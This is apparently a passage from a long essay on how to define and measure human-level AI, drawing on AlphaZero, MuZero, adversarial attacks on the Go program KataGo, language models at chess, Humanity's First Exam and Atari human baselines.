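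### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) object to the human yardstick on different grounds, arguing that people only seem to have general intelligence. Their four-person team includes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who used to work at Meta.

Proponents of this view argue that evolution specialised us for surviving in the physical world. Walking through a crowded room feels easy and chess feels hard, but engineers have found chess much easier to automate. This is known as Moravec's paradox. Proponents also argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, isn't good at chess, because programs play far better and are no longer difficult to write. We call him good only because we compare him with other people. The same would apply to Lee Sedol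 at Go.

Carlsen's losses to computers show that people are not the best possible chess players. They don't show that people are narrow, because a person's breadth depends on how many different things they can learn. A comparison with computers is also no more objective than a comparison with people, because the only absolute standard in chess is perfect play, which no program is known to reach.

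Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must be able to *do* tasks straight away or *learn* to do them, and by the scope of those tasks. The scope can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. For example, OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that do important human tasks, while ARC Prize defines it as a system that can learn whatever humans can.

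They also set three criteria for a useful definition, and find that the existing ones each fail at least one of them.

- **Feasible.** It must be possible in theory to build what the definition describes. They say universal intelligence fails because nothing with finite resources could do well in every computable environment.
- **Consistent.** A definition that claims to be about general intelligence must not restrict itself to human abilities. They reject the definitions of Hendrycks, Chollet and others on this ground.
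- **Assessable.** There must be a clear way to measure progress. They say OpenAI's charter fails because testers would need an ever-growing list of tasks.

Legg and Hutter's formula is a scale, though the feasibility objection treats it as a target. A low score would still measure universal intelligence, just as a thermometer is useful although nothing can be infinitely hot. The consistency objection is about the word "general", so it doesn't apply to a definition that claims to describe only *human-level* intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that the wording matters, because people who think of humans as general will try to copy them and miss better goals. That is a reason to aim for something else, but it doesn't make "human-level" incoherent.

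### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They consider this feasible because the system only has to learn a skill when someone needs it, and doesn't need to have every skill at once. They say progress can be measured by how quickly a system learns new skills.

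They expect specialists to remain better than generalists. Their example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which made large advances because its developers designed it for that one problem. A system that also had to fold laundry would probably be worse at predicting protein shapes, unless it contained separate specialised parts. They would therefore accept the Go program's narrowness as normal, but it falls short of SAI because it can't become good at anything else.

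But Goldfeder and colleagues still rely on the human yardstick. To find out whether a system can exceed people at any human task, testers need to know which tasks those are and how well people do them. Outside the human range, the assessment depends on which tasks are "useful", a term they leave for others to define.

Learning speed is also ambiguous, because it can be measured by time or by the number of games played. A program that played five million games of Go in a week would be fast by the first measure and very slow by the second. Proponents of this view also care about range, which speed alone doesn't capture, so testers would still have to sample many types of task, as Chollet's approach requires.

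### General or universal?

The dispute became public in December 2025, before the paper appeared. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that the idea of general intelligence makes no sense because it refers to human intelligence, which is specialised. He said people are bad at chess and Go because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

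Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent. By "general" he means that a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He describes brains and large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program with unlimited time and memory. He also finds it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

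Goldfeder and colleagues answer that they haven't confused the two ideas, since humans have neither kind of intelligence. We don't act intelligently in every computable environment, and we can't adapt to every computable task. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, we have too little time, memory and attention to deal with more than a tiny fraction of possible problems.

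Comparing people to Turing machines proves little. A person with enough paper could follow Deep Blue's program by hand, but at one position a second, they would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. A laptop is an approximate Turing machine too, and nobody thinks this makes it intelligent. Being able to run any program is also different from being able to *learn* it, which means finding the right program from experience.

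Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is more persuasive, because it concerns what people have done with limited time and memory. No Go program invented Go or wanted a new game after mastering it. But the remark supports only the claim that human abilities are broad, which is weaker than the claim that we could learn anything computable.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also use the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that a truly general learner is impossible. Chollet uses the same theorem to argue that intelligence has no absolute scale.

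Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version of it by counting. Suppose a program has to learn who wins from each of five Go positions, and has seen the results for three. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign winners to the five positions, and four of them fit the known results. Black wins the fourth position in two of these and White in the other two. If all 32 assignments were equally likely to begin with, the program would be right about the fourth position half the time, however it made its prediction. More generally, with *n* questions, *k* possible answers to each, and *m* answers already known, k^(n−m) complete sets of answers fit the evidence, and k^(n−m−1) of them give any particular answer to the next question.

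Learning from earlier problems which methods work doesn't help, because the choice of method is then another thing to learn, and the same count applies. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature is born with a fixed answer to every possible question, and each day the creatures that answer that day's question wrongly die. If the original population contained every possible set of answers in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth, even though they have answered every question correctly so far. Evolution can favour good learners only if the starting population already leans towards the patterns in the world.

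The proof depends on every possible set of answers being equally likely, which isn't true in the real world. In Go, similar positions usually have similar results, which is why AlphaGo's value network could learn to judge positions it had never seen. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes the point in terms of algorithmic complexity. Almost all randomly chosen data is patternless. At most about one random string of bits in 500,000 has a description 20 bits shorter than itself. Real data usually has a much shorter description because it contains patterns.

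Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether a network built for one type of data could handle another. They rearranged data tables, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. These tables contain nothing like the shapes in a photograph, yet the networks fitted the true labels better than random ones. Language models also gave higher probability to simple number sequences, even before training. The researchers conclude that a single learner biased towards simple patterns can work across very different problems, and note that a few general designs have replaced many specialised ones.

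The theorem rules out a learner that beats every other on all conceivable problems, but not one that learns well across the problems our world contains, which is all that matters for human-level intelligence. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) draws the more modest lesson that every claim of general learning assumes some distribution of tasks, whether or not anyone states it. Past data can't prove that future problems will have patterns too, but this limit applies equally to predicting that the sun will rise tomorrow and is no special difficulty for general machines.

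Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This assumes that work on one task doesn't help with the others. They accept that training on related tasks can help, but note that tasks can also interfere with each other. A specialist may well remain better than a generalist at protein folding, but human-level intelligence doesn't require a machine to beat every specialist, which no person can do.

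### Testing machines that have passed us

Even researchers who start with a human yardstick need another measure once machines exceed it. *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (Hernández-Orallo, 2020) distinguishes four situations.

| Situation | Example | What "better than human" means |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The Turing test | Nothing, because the aim is to resemble a person |
| Projectional | Scores in *Pac-Man* | A higher number in arbitrary units |
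| Transitional | Recognising objects in photographs | Success on harder versions, such as blurred pictures |
| Universal | Diagnosing brain cancer | More diagnoses that later events confirm |

One program reached the maximum *Pac-Man* score of 999,990, almost four times the best human score of 266,330 and about 64 times the average player's. This doesn't mean the program is four times as good as the best human, because the game's designers could have awarded points differently.

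Performance above the human level is easier to measure in Go than in most tasks. The rules determine who won, and programs can play each other, so AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 result showed an improvement far above the human level without anyone having to judge its moves. But when people supply the right answers for a set of photographs, a machine can be "superhuman" only by agreeing with those people more often than the average person does.

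Researchers usually replace a test once machines reach the human score. Hernández-Orallo doubts that this can continue, because people have to think of the new questions and often have to check the answers. Checking is easy for some hard problems, such as finding a way out of a maze, but not for others, such as translating a poem. He proposes that machines take over as testers and adjust each question to the ability of the system being tested, since testers learn little from very easy or very hard questions. For poems, someone would still have to establish that the machine judges translations better than people do.

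### Why many researchers still compare machines with people

Humans are our only clear example of broad intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues report that Hendrycks, Morris and their co-authors keep the human reference for this reason. Legg and Hutter also depend on the human example. They took their definition from psychologists' writing about people, and they find it reasonable that their formula ranks Deep Blue below a crude but flexible learner. If the formula had ranked Deep Blue above every person, few would have accepted it as a measure of intelligence.

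Goertzel's remark is compatible with this. Sea level is an arbitrary height, but people who live on the coast have good reason to care about it. Similarly, a government planning for unemployment needs to know when machines will be able to do what workers do. A score for universal intelligence wouldn't help, even if someone could calculate it. This is why AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will outperform human workers. Hernández-Orallo considers predictions about "human-level" intelligence unverifiable because the term is so vague, but forecasters on Metaculus keep the comparison and attach specific tests to it.

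LeCun himself still uses the phrase. In January 2026, a month after his argument with Hassabis, both men spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Fortune (2026) reported that each separately denied that the large language models of the time were a path to human-level intelligence.

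## Does mastery of one game show a general ability?

None of the definitions above counts a Go program as having human-level intelligence. But DeepMind's work after AlphaGo gives some reason to think that mastering Go showed a general ability, because the method that produced a Go champion needed hardly any changes to produce champions at other games.

### One method, sixty games

Strong chess programs used to rely on a lot of built-in chess knowledge. Stockfish, the champion program of 2016, scored positions using hand-written features such as pawn structure and king safety, and followed rules about which moves it could safely ignore. Adapting such a program to another game took a lot of work. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which replaced all these features and rules with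 self-play.

A method invented for Go might not have worked for chess. A pattern of stones usually means the same thing wherever it appears on a Go board, and rotating the board changes nothing, which suits the type of network AlphaGo used. In chess, pawns only move forwards and a queen can cross the board in one move. In shogi, a captured piece changes sides and can return to the board almost anywhere. Silver and colleagues removed the shortcuts that relied on Go's symmetry, then used the same network design and settings for all three games, except for the amount of random noise that made the program explore, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves.

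| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses |
| Shogi | Elmo, the 2017 champion program | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days' training | 60 wins, 40 losses |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two, though it used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate its practice games. Critics said the match conditions handicapped Stockfish, but AlphaZero also won a longer match under fairer conditions, in results DeepMind published in 2018. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and independently discovered the twelve openings that people play most often.

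AlphaZero still needed programmers to supply the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed most of that help. Their program, MuZero, learns three functions:

- The first turns what the program observes, such as a board or a video-game screen, into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
- The second takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
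- The third takes a hidden state and predicts which actions are promising and how well things will turn out.

MuZero looks ahead by applying the second function repeatedly, so its search doesn't need the rules. Training only requires the hidden states to produce accurate predictions of rewards, results and good moves, so they don't have to look like a Go board.

MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero and matched it at chess and shogi. The same algorithm also learned 57 Atari video games and beat the best previous learning program on 42 of them. In Go, MuZero's learned model was good enough for it to keep up with AlphaZero even when both searched for ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. Saying that MuZero learned the board games without the rules is a slight exaggeration, because it was told which moves were legal in the current position and who won at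 the end. But it had to work out what each move would do.

The other evidence is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly ever have played at that stage. The policy network, which had learned from human games, estimated the chance of a person choosing it at about one in 10,000. The search chose it anyway, and AlphaGo won. Plaat reports that some commentators described AlphaGo's surprising moves as beautiful and creative, and that professionals now study its games for ideas. A program that only repeated what people had taught it could not have had this effect.

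### The method and the player

These results show that the training method is fairly general, but each trained player was still narrow. MuZero, like AlphaZero, learned each game separately, so sixty games required sixty trained players.

Programmers also did some of the work of adapting AlphaZero to each game. They designed a different way of encoding moves for each one, so its networks have 362 move outputs for Go, 4,672 for chess and 11,259 for shogi. They based these encodings on the basic rules, without using any knowledge of strategy, so AlphaZero received much less help than Stockfish. But a person can move from chess to shogi without needing this kind of redesign.

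The method needs a clear score, an enormous number of attempts, and the chance to start again after every failure. MuZero also doesn't directly address games like poker, in which players can't see each other's cards. Many human tasks, such as raising a child or negotiating a treaty, meet none of the method's requirements and also involve hidden information.

Move 37 is evidence that AlphaGo could be original within Go, finding good moves outside the range that people normally considered. But a program can be original in one game and useless at everything else. The same match also exposed a weakness in AlphaGo's play. In the fourth game, Lee's 78th move was one that AlphaGo rated about as improbable as move 37. AlphaGo replied badly, took several moves to detect that it was losing, and lost the game.

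### What chess skill reveals about a person

Most of us would reasonably assume that a chess master is clever in other ways, but the evidence for this is weaker than people tend to think.

In *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (2016), Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues combined the results of 19 studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A correlation of 0 would mean that knowing one was no help in predicting the other, and 1 would mean that it predicted the other exactly. Chess skill had almost the same correlation with short-term memory, speed of thinking and general knowledge.

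A correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and reasoning accounts for about 6% of the variation between people. Someone who plays chess better than 98% of the population would, on average, reason better than about 68% of it. The correlation was stronger among young players (0.32) than adults (0.11), and among unranked players (0.32) than ranked ones (0.14). Perhaps ability matters most when people start playing, and practice matters more later.

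It seems that able people tend to become better at chess, while chess does little for their other abilities. In 2016, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of chess lessons in schools and found a moderate average benefit for mathematics and other skills. But hardly any of the studies compared chess with another new activity, so the children might have improved because of the extra attention or excitement. When Sala and Gobet looked at better-designed experiments in 2017, the benefit almost disappeared. A trial in about 100 English schools also found no effect on mathematics a year after the lessons ended.

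Even the modest inference from chess skill to reasoning ability in people doesn't extend to Deep Blue, which didn't learn chess with the abilities that people use elsewhere. If Deep Blue played six standard deviations above the human average, a correlation of 0.24 would predict reasoning about 1.4 standard deviations above average, equivalent to an IQ of 122. Yet Deep Blue could not have understood any question on an IQ test. The prediction fails because the psychologists who found the correlation sampled people, not machines.

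### How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

Experiments on KataGo, a free program that learned largely through self-play and is far stronger than any person, cast doubt on whether a superhuman program has a general understanding even of Go.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. They froze KataGo so that it couldn't learn from its defeats, and had the adversary play it repeatedly. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary learned to find this particular opponent's mistakes, whereas an ordinary self-play program learns to beat a player like itself.

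*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes two successful attacks on the Go program KataGo. The first tricked KataGo into passing too early, so that it lost under the scoring rules used for computer games. Many Go players thought this was a technicality. The second won by capturing stones, and beat KataGo in more than 97% of games at a setting where KataGo was superhuman. Giving KataGo far more time to search reduced the attack's win rate but didn't remove the weakness.

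The trick is roughly to make a small group of stones in KataGo's area, let KataGo surround it with a closed ring, and then surround the ring from the outside, slowly filling its liberties. KataGo's network continues to rate the ring as safe, so KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late and loses the whole huge group at once. One conjecture is that the network, which passes information between neighbouring points, counts the same liberties more than once as the information goes round the ring.

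The adversary won without playing Go well in the usual sense, and its opening moves looked strange, but people could understand what it was doing. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied its games and then won 14 out of 15 against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play. For years before this, no one had consistently beaten such a program on equal terms.

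KataGo's developers responded by adding ring-shaped positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) by training a new adversary against each improved program.

| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of the attack | 91% |
| Several rounds of training against new adversaries | 81% |
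| A different type of network, called a vision transformer | 78% |

Some of the defences worked against the original attack, but most of the new attacks that succeeded were variations on the same ring. The retrained programs seem to have learned about only particular kinds of ring, whereas a person who understood why the ring was in danger could deal with every variation by counting its liberties correctly.

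These results show that a program can win almost every normal game while lacking a simple idea that applies throughout Go. Normal games between strong players rarely include large rings, so neither self-play nor matches against champions had exposed the problem. Later Go programs may not all have the same fault.

### A slightly different Breakout

An adversary searches for the worst possible case. A gentler test is to change a familiar game without trying to make the change especially damaging.

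In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues at the AI company Vicarious trained a standard learning program called A3C on Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They then tested it on altered versions of the game without further training. When they moved the paddle slightly higher, A3C averaged about 1 point a game. When they put an unbreakable wall in front of the bricks, it averaged about 10.

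Their own program, Schema Networks, averaged 41 and 35 on the same two tests. It learned rules about objects, such as what happens when a ball touches a brick, and used them to plan. Those rules still held when the paddle moved, so most of what it had learned remained useful.

The comparison was not entirely fair, because Schema Networks received a list of the objects on the screen while A3C had to work from the image. In a second test, the researchers gave A3C information about the objects too. Its average rose to 11 with the higher paddle, still far below Schema Networks' 41, and stayed about the same with the wall. The researchers were also testing their own system against a competing one, and A3C is now very old. The experiment is useful mainly because it shows that two programs can learn the same game but gain different knowledge. We can't tell which kind of knowledge a program has from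 its score on the original game.

### Language models at the chessboard

A single trained language model can play chess and discuss the game afterwards, so it avoids the main objection to AlphaZero. But early evidence on how language models play chess was mixed.

In 2023, hobbyists found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct played chess at about the level of a decent club player, although some newer chat models played much worse. In August 2025, Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament for eight general-purpose models, which could not use chess programs. OpenAI's o3 won, beating xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in the final. Magnus Carlsen, who was commentating, put o3's strength at around 1200 on the usual rating scale, roughly that of a casual club player. Kimi K2 lost its match because it kept proposing illegal moves.

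Developers had trained these models on large amounts of text about chess, including records of games, so a correct opening move could come from memory. Wu, Qiu and colleagues checked for this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) by swapping the starting positions of the knights and bishops, then asking whether a sequence of opening moves was legal. GPT-4 did much worse than with the normal arrangement, even though it could identify the pieces' new positions. A person who knows how the pieces move should find the new question only slightly harder.

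Specialised training can produce much better results. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a single language model on chess, Connect Four, Hex and a chess variant with a shuffled starting row. With search, the model reached grandmaster level at chess. Using one model removes the need for a separate network for each game. The developers still chose the four games and supplied the training data, so the result shows breadth only across games they had prepared the model for.

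None of these models is close to the best in late 2026, so their results don't show how well a current model plays. A current model might also write a chess program and let that choose the moves. If it did so without help, the result would reflect its programming ability much more than its own skill at chess.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

More recent evidence about language models concerns everyday questions. Today's models can solve very hard mathematical problems, which in a person would suggest wide ability. If they still fail at things almost anyone can do, success at hard mathematics is a poor guide to their other abilities, much as success at Go was.

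*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind test of this, published in November. The test has 544 elementary questions, some in words and some with pictures. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The questions in Humanity's First Exam come in families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. To pass a family on the strictest measure, a model must answer each of its four questions correctly on all four attempts.

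The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but on the strict measure they passed an average of 85.8% of families. The best was GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, with 92.4%, and the worst of the 18 models tested passed 18.6%. When Kelly and colleagues counted a family as solved if a model succeeded at least once in several tries, the top five scored 100%, so these models could do every type of task, but not consistently.

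Random mistakes can't explain all of the failures. Astra got 97.8% of single answers right, according to Faisal. If every answer had the same independent chance of being right, Astra would have passed only about 70% of families, since 0.978 to the 16th power is 0.70. It passed 92.4%, so its errors must have been concentrated in a small number of families, which suggests specific weaknesses. Across the models, 73% of wrong answers involved seeing something incorrectly, and more reasoning time helped much less with visual questions than with questions about text or symbols.

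The test's questions were selected because models find them unusually difficult, so its scores don't show that the best models fail at about one everyday task in twelve. The designers began with widely shared examples of AI mistakes on social media. They kept a question only if at least one of five models, tested in May and June 2026, got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if the failure would seem absurd to a person. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026) also reports significant progress on these weaknesses over the previous six months. The company is now offering prizes for new everyday questions that models still get wrong, which should keep the test hard but will make its scores even less representative.

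### People have blind spots too

Such silly mistakes don't prove that a mind lacks real understanding, because people make silly mistakes too. We see two equal lines as different lengths when someone adds arrowheads to them, and we miss obvious changes in a scene while paying attention to something else.

On Humanity's First Exam, Faisal reports that human raters answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single attempt, a lower score than the best models achieved. This figure comes from a news report and probably overstates human accuracy, because the designers kept only questions that at least three of four raters got right. If human errors were independent, a person with that accuracy would answer 16 out of 16 questions correctly only about 21% of the time. People's errors no doubt cluster too, so the real chance should be higher, but there is no reason to expect it to be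 close to 100%.

*Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* describes a distinction from cognitive science between competence, which is an underlying ability, and performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's beliefs because the question confused her. Similarly, a model may fail because of a question's format. Testers also often give people instructions and practice trials that they don't give to models. Researchers can also be biased against machines by holding them to standards that people don't meet.

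This objection to the KataGo experiments has some merit. The adversary played a huge number of games against an opponent that could not learn, and nobody has tested a person this way. If we could erase Lee Sedol's memory after every game and let a program play him a million times, the program might well find a strange sequence of moves that beat him repeatedly.

But Lee has a memory, which matters to the comparison. A professional who lost a large ring of stones would look for the cause after the game and would probably not lose another the same way the next week. KataGo repeated the mistake until its developers retrained it, and the retrained versions lost to variations. People and machines both have blind spots. The more important differences are how much experience a player needs to correct one and whether the correction also works in cases that look different.

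Testers could measure whether a Go program learns from a newly found weakness as quickly as people do. They would let an adversary find the weakness, then show the program a few of the games it lost and let it adjust without help from its developers. Strong human players would see the same games. The testers would then try new versions of the trick that neither the program nor the players had seen. If the program recovered after seeing as few losses as the people needed, and avoided the new versions too, the original weakness would be little evidence against its understanding of Go.

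To find out whether mastering one game helps a machine beyond that game, testers could teach shogi to a network that had mastered chess and to a network of the same design that started from random settings. Suppose the fresh network needed a million games to reach a certain standard and the chess-trained network needed 400,000. The earlier training would have saved 600,000 games. A third network, first trained for just as long on something unrelated, would show whether the saving came from chess. This can't be determined from AlphaZero's published results, because each of its players learned its game from scratch.

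However, failing to transfer chess skill to distant tasks would not put a machine below people, since studies of chess lessons suggest that people also transfer very little from chess to mathematics. A chess master can learn mathematics because she had a general ability to learn before she learned chess. To find out whether a machine has such an ability, researchers would need the kind of test Chollet recommends, because mastering another game would not show it.

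## Which human, how much practice and what prior knowledge to compare

To test whether a Go program learns from its defeats as quickly as people do, testers have to choose which people to compare it with. Beginners and professionals would set different standards, and so would players with an hour to study the lost games and players with a month. Testers also have to decide how to account for what the players already knew. Any claim that a machine is "human-level" depends on the same choices, and research on video games shows how much they matter.

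### A games tester and 58 world records

In 2015 DeepMind published a program called DQN, which learned 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, compared it with a professional games tester. Both played without sound. For each game, they calculated

100 × (DQN's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score)

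so that pressing buttons at random gives 0% and playing as well as the tester gives 100%. They counted 75% or more as human-level, and DQN reached this in 29 of the 49 games. "Human-level" therefore meant getting three-quarters of the way from random play to one person's score.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, used each game's world record as the human standard instead of the professional tester's scores, which they described as a beginner's. The table applies both standards to Breakout. Rainbow-IQN is their own program, a descendant of DQN.

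| Player | Points at Breakout | Tester = 100% | World record = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 1.5 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepMind's tester | 30.5 | 100% | 3% |
| Rainbow-IQN | 175.5 | 600% | 20% |
| World-record holder | 864 | 2,974% | 100% |

In Breakout, the program is six times as good as the tester but one-fifth as good as the record holder. The choice of person matters in other games too. An earlier program, Rainbow, had a median score of about 200% measured against the tester and 4.2% measured against the records. Under stricter conditions, Rainbow-IQN had a median of 3.1% against the records and beat the record in only four of 58 games.

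The tester would also score poorly by this measure. In the median game, the record is 4,400% on the tester's scale, so the tester would get about 2.3% on the record scale, slightly below Rainbow-IQN.

World records are also a harsh standard. A record is the best result anyone has registered, often after hours of continuous play, while Toromanoff and colleagues scored programs by their average over 100 games. Even the record holder would usually fall short of the record. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues that records represent the human level better than the tester does, and objects to calling a program superhuman because it beat the tester's scores on all 57 games of a standard set. The objection is right about "superhuman", which implies beating the best people. But no human would qualify as "human-level" if the term required matching world records at dozens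 of games.

The tester's scores can also distort comparisons when they are barely above those from random play. At Video Pinball, the tester got 17,668 points and random play got 15,721. Dividing by such a small gap turns a modest improvement in points into an enormous percentage. The record of 89 million points works out at about 4.6 million per cent, and this one game accounts for roughly four-fifths of the average that Toromanoff and colleagues give for all the records. Medians are much less sensitive to such cases.

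Some low scores also had little to do with ability. During training, the programs received at most one point of reward at a time, however many points the game awarded. In Bowling, knocking down pins one by one therefore earned more reward than a strike. The program learned to avoid strikes, while the human record holder was playing for the full score.

### Games and hours of practice

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself before it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Lake and colleagues estimate that Lee had played around 50,000 games in his life, or about five a day since early childhood. At that rate, he would need about 2,700 years to play 4.9 million games.

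Counting only the games Lee played leaves out some of what he learned from. He had teachers, and he studied other people's games and ideas that players had worked out over centuries. AlphaGo Zero had no such help. If we added a share of the games behind that inherited knowledge to Lee's total, the gap would be smaller, though nobody knows by how much.

DQN trained on 200 million frames of each Atari game, which is more than 900 hours at normal speed, while the human tester had about two hours of practice. DQN still got less than a tenth of the tester's score at Frostbite. Lake and colleagues report that improved versions came close to the tester after similar amounts of training, but that after two hours such a program was barely better than random. The tester was no expert, scoring 4,335 points when the world record is 454,830.

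Later programs needed far less practice. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, a modified version of MuZero that trained for two hours on each of 26 games. Its median score was 116% of the tester's and its average was 190%. It beat the tester in 14 of the 26 games. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) raised the median to 129% and the average to 243% on the same test.

Machines no longer always need hundreds of times as much practice as a person to reach this standard at Atari games. But the two hours count only new play, which these programs can go over many times. DQN did something similar, and Mnih and colleagues compare it to the way the brain seems to replay recent experiences during rest, so people may also keep learning from two hours of play after it ends. Researchers had also spent years improving programs on these games, so the designs probably reflected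 some knowledge of Atari, even though each network started from random settings.

### What people know before they start

A person starting an unfamiliar game already knows a lot about it. Lake and colleagues call the earliest part of this knowledge "start-up software". Infants expect objects to be solid and to keep existing, and they understand that other people have goals. A child who watches someone play a new video game can therefore work out which things on the screen are good and which are bad.

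In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then made versions that changed the game's appearance to remove familiar cues but kept the same layout and shortest route. They recruited 120 people online for each version and told them nothing about the game's goal.

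| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space disguised, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
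| All of these cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

People took about eleven times as long to finish the video game when all the visual cues were removed. The true effect is probably larger, because many players gave up on that version. Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing. General knowledge, such as the idea that distinct objects are worth investigating, mattered more than knowing what a key or a spike is.

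The players still had some advantages in the hardest version, because things fell downwards and the left arrow key moved the character left. When Dubey and colleagues turned the original game on its side or reversed the controls, players took close to three minutes.

Prior knowledge about the pictures doesn't explain the whole difference between people and the programs of the time. In a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 actions with the normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. A learning program needed about 4 million either way. The unfamiliar pictures cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. Even if they had made people eleven times slower, people would still have needed over a hundred times fewer actions than the program. The remaining advantage could come from better learning or from knowledge that the pictures didn't affect, such as the expectation that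 a game has a goal.

Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another game, 30 players saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space, and a program moving at random collected almost four times as much.

A machine can learn about as fast as people if it starts with similar knowledge. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a program called EMPA, tested on 90 simple video games. EMPA considers many possible sets of rules and favors those that best explain what it has observed. It explores by bringing together types of object it hasn't yet seen touch, then uses the most probable rules to plan how to win.

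Tsividis and colleagues recruited 300 people, of whom 20 played each game. Objects appeared as coloured blocks, so neither the people nor the program could use pictures as clues. The researchers measured learning efficiency by multiplying the share of levels won by the levels won per action. A player who wins all five levels in 500 actions scores 1 × 5/500 = 0.01. One who wins four of the five in 100,000 actions scores 0.8 × 4/100,000 = 0.000032, about 300 times less.

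EMPA performed within a factor of ten of people on 79 of the 90 games, and did better than them on roughly two-thirds. DDQN, an improved version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games. In a game about pushing boxes into holes, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 actions. DDQN took 250,000 actions to win the first two levels and never won the rest.

EMPA had a lot of help, though. It received a list of the objects and their positions instead of an image, and it described possible rules in the same language that programmers had used to write the games, with ready-made concepts such as pushing, destroying and picking up. For games with ten types of object, this language allows more than 3.6 × 10^37 sets of rules, but about 125 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to pick out one of them. Tsividis and colleagues say it remains open whether the approach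 would work in a world that fits the program's concepts less neatly.

### Does a language model's pretraining count as practice?

Suppose a language model learns an unfamiliar game in an hour. We could count its practice as that hour alone, or as the hour plus all of its pretraining, the stage in which it learned to predict text.

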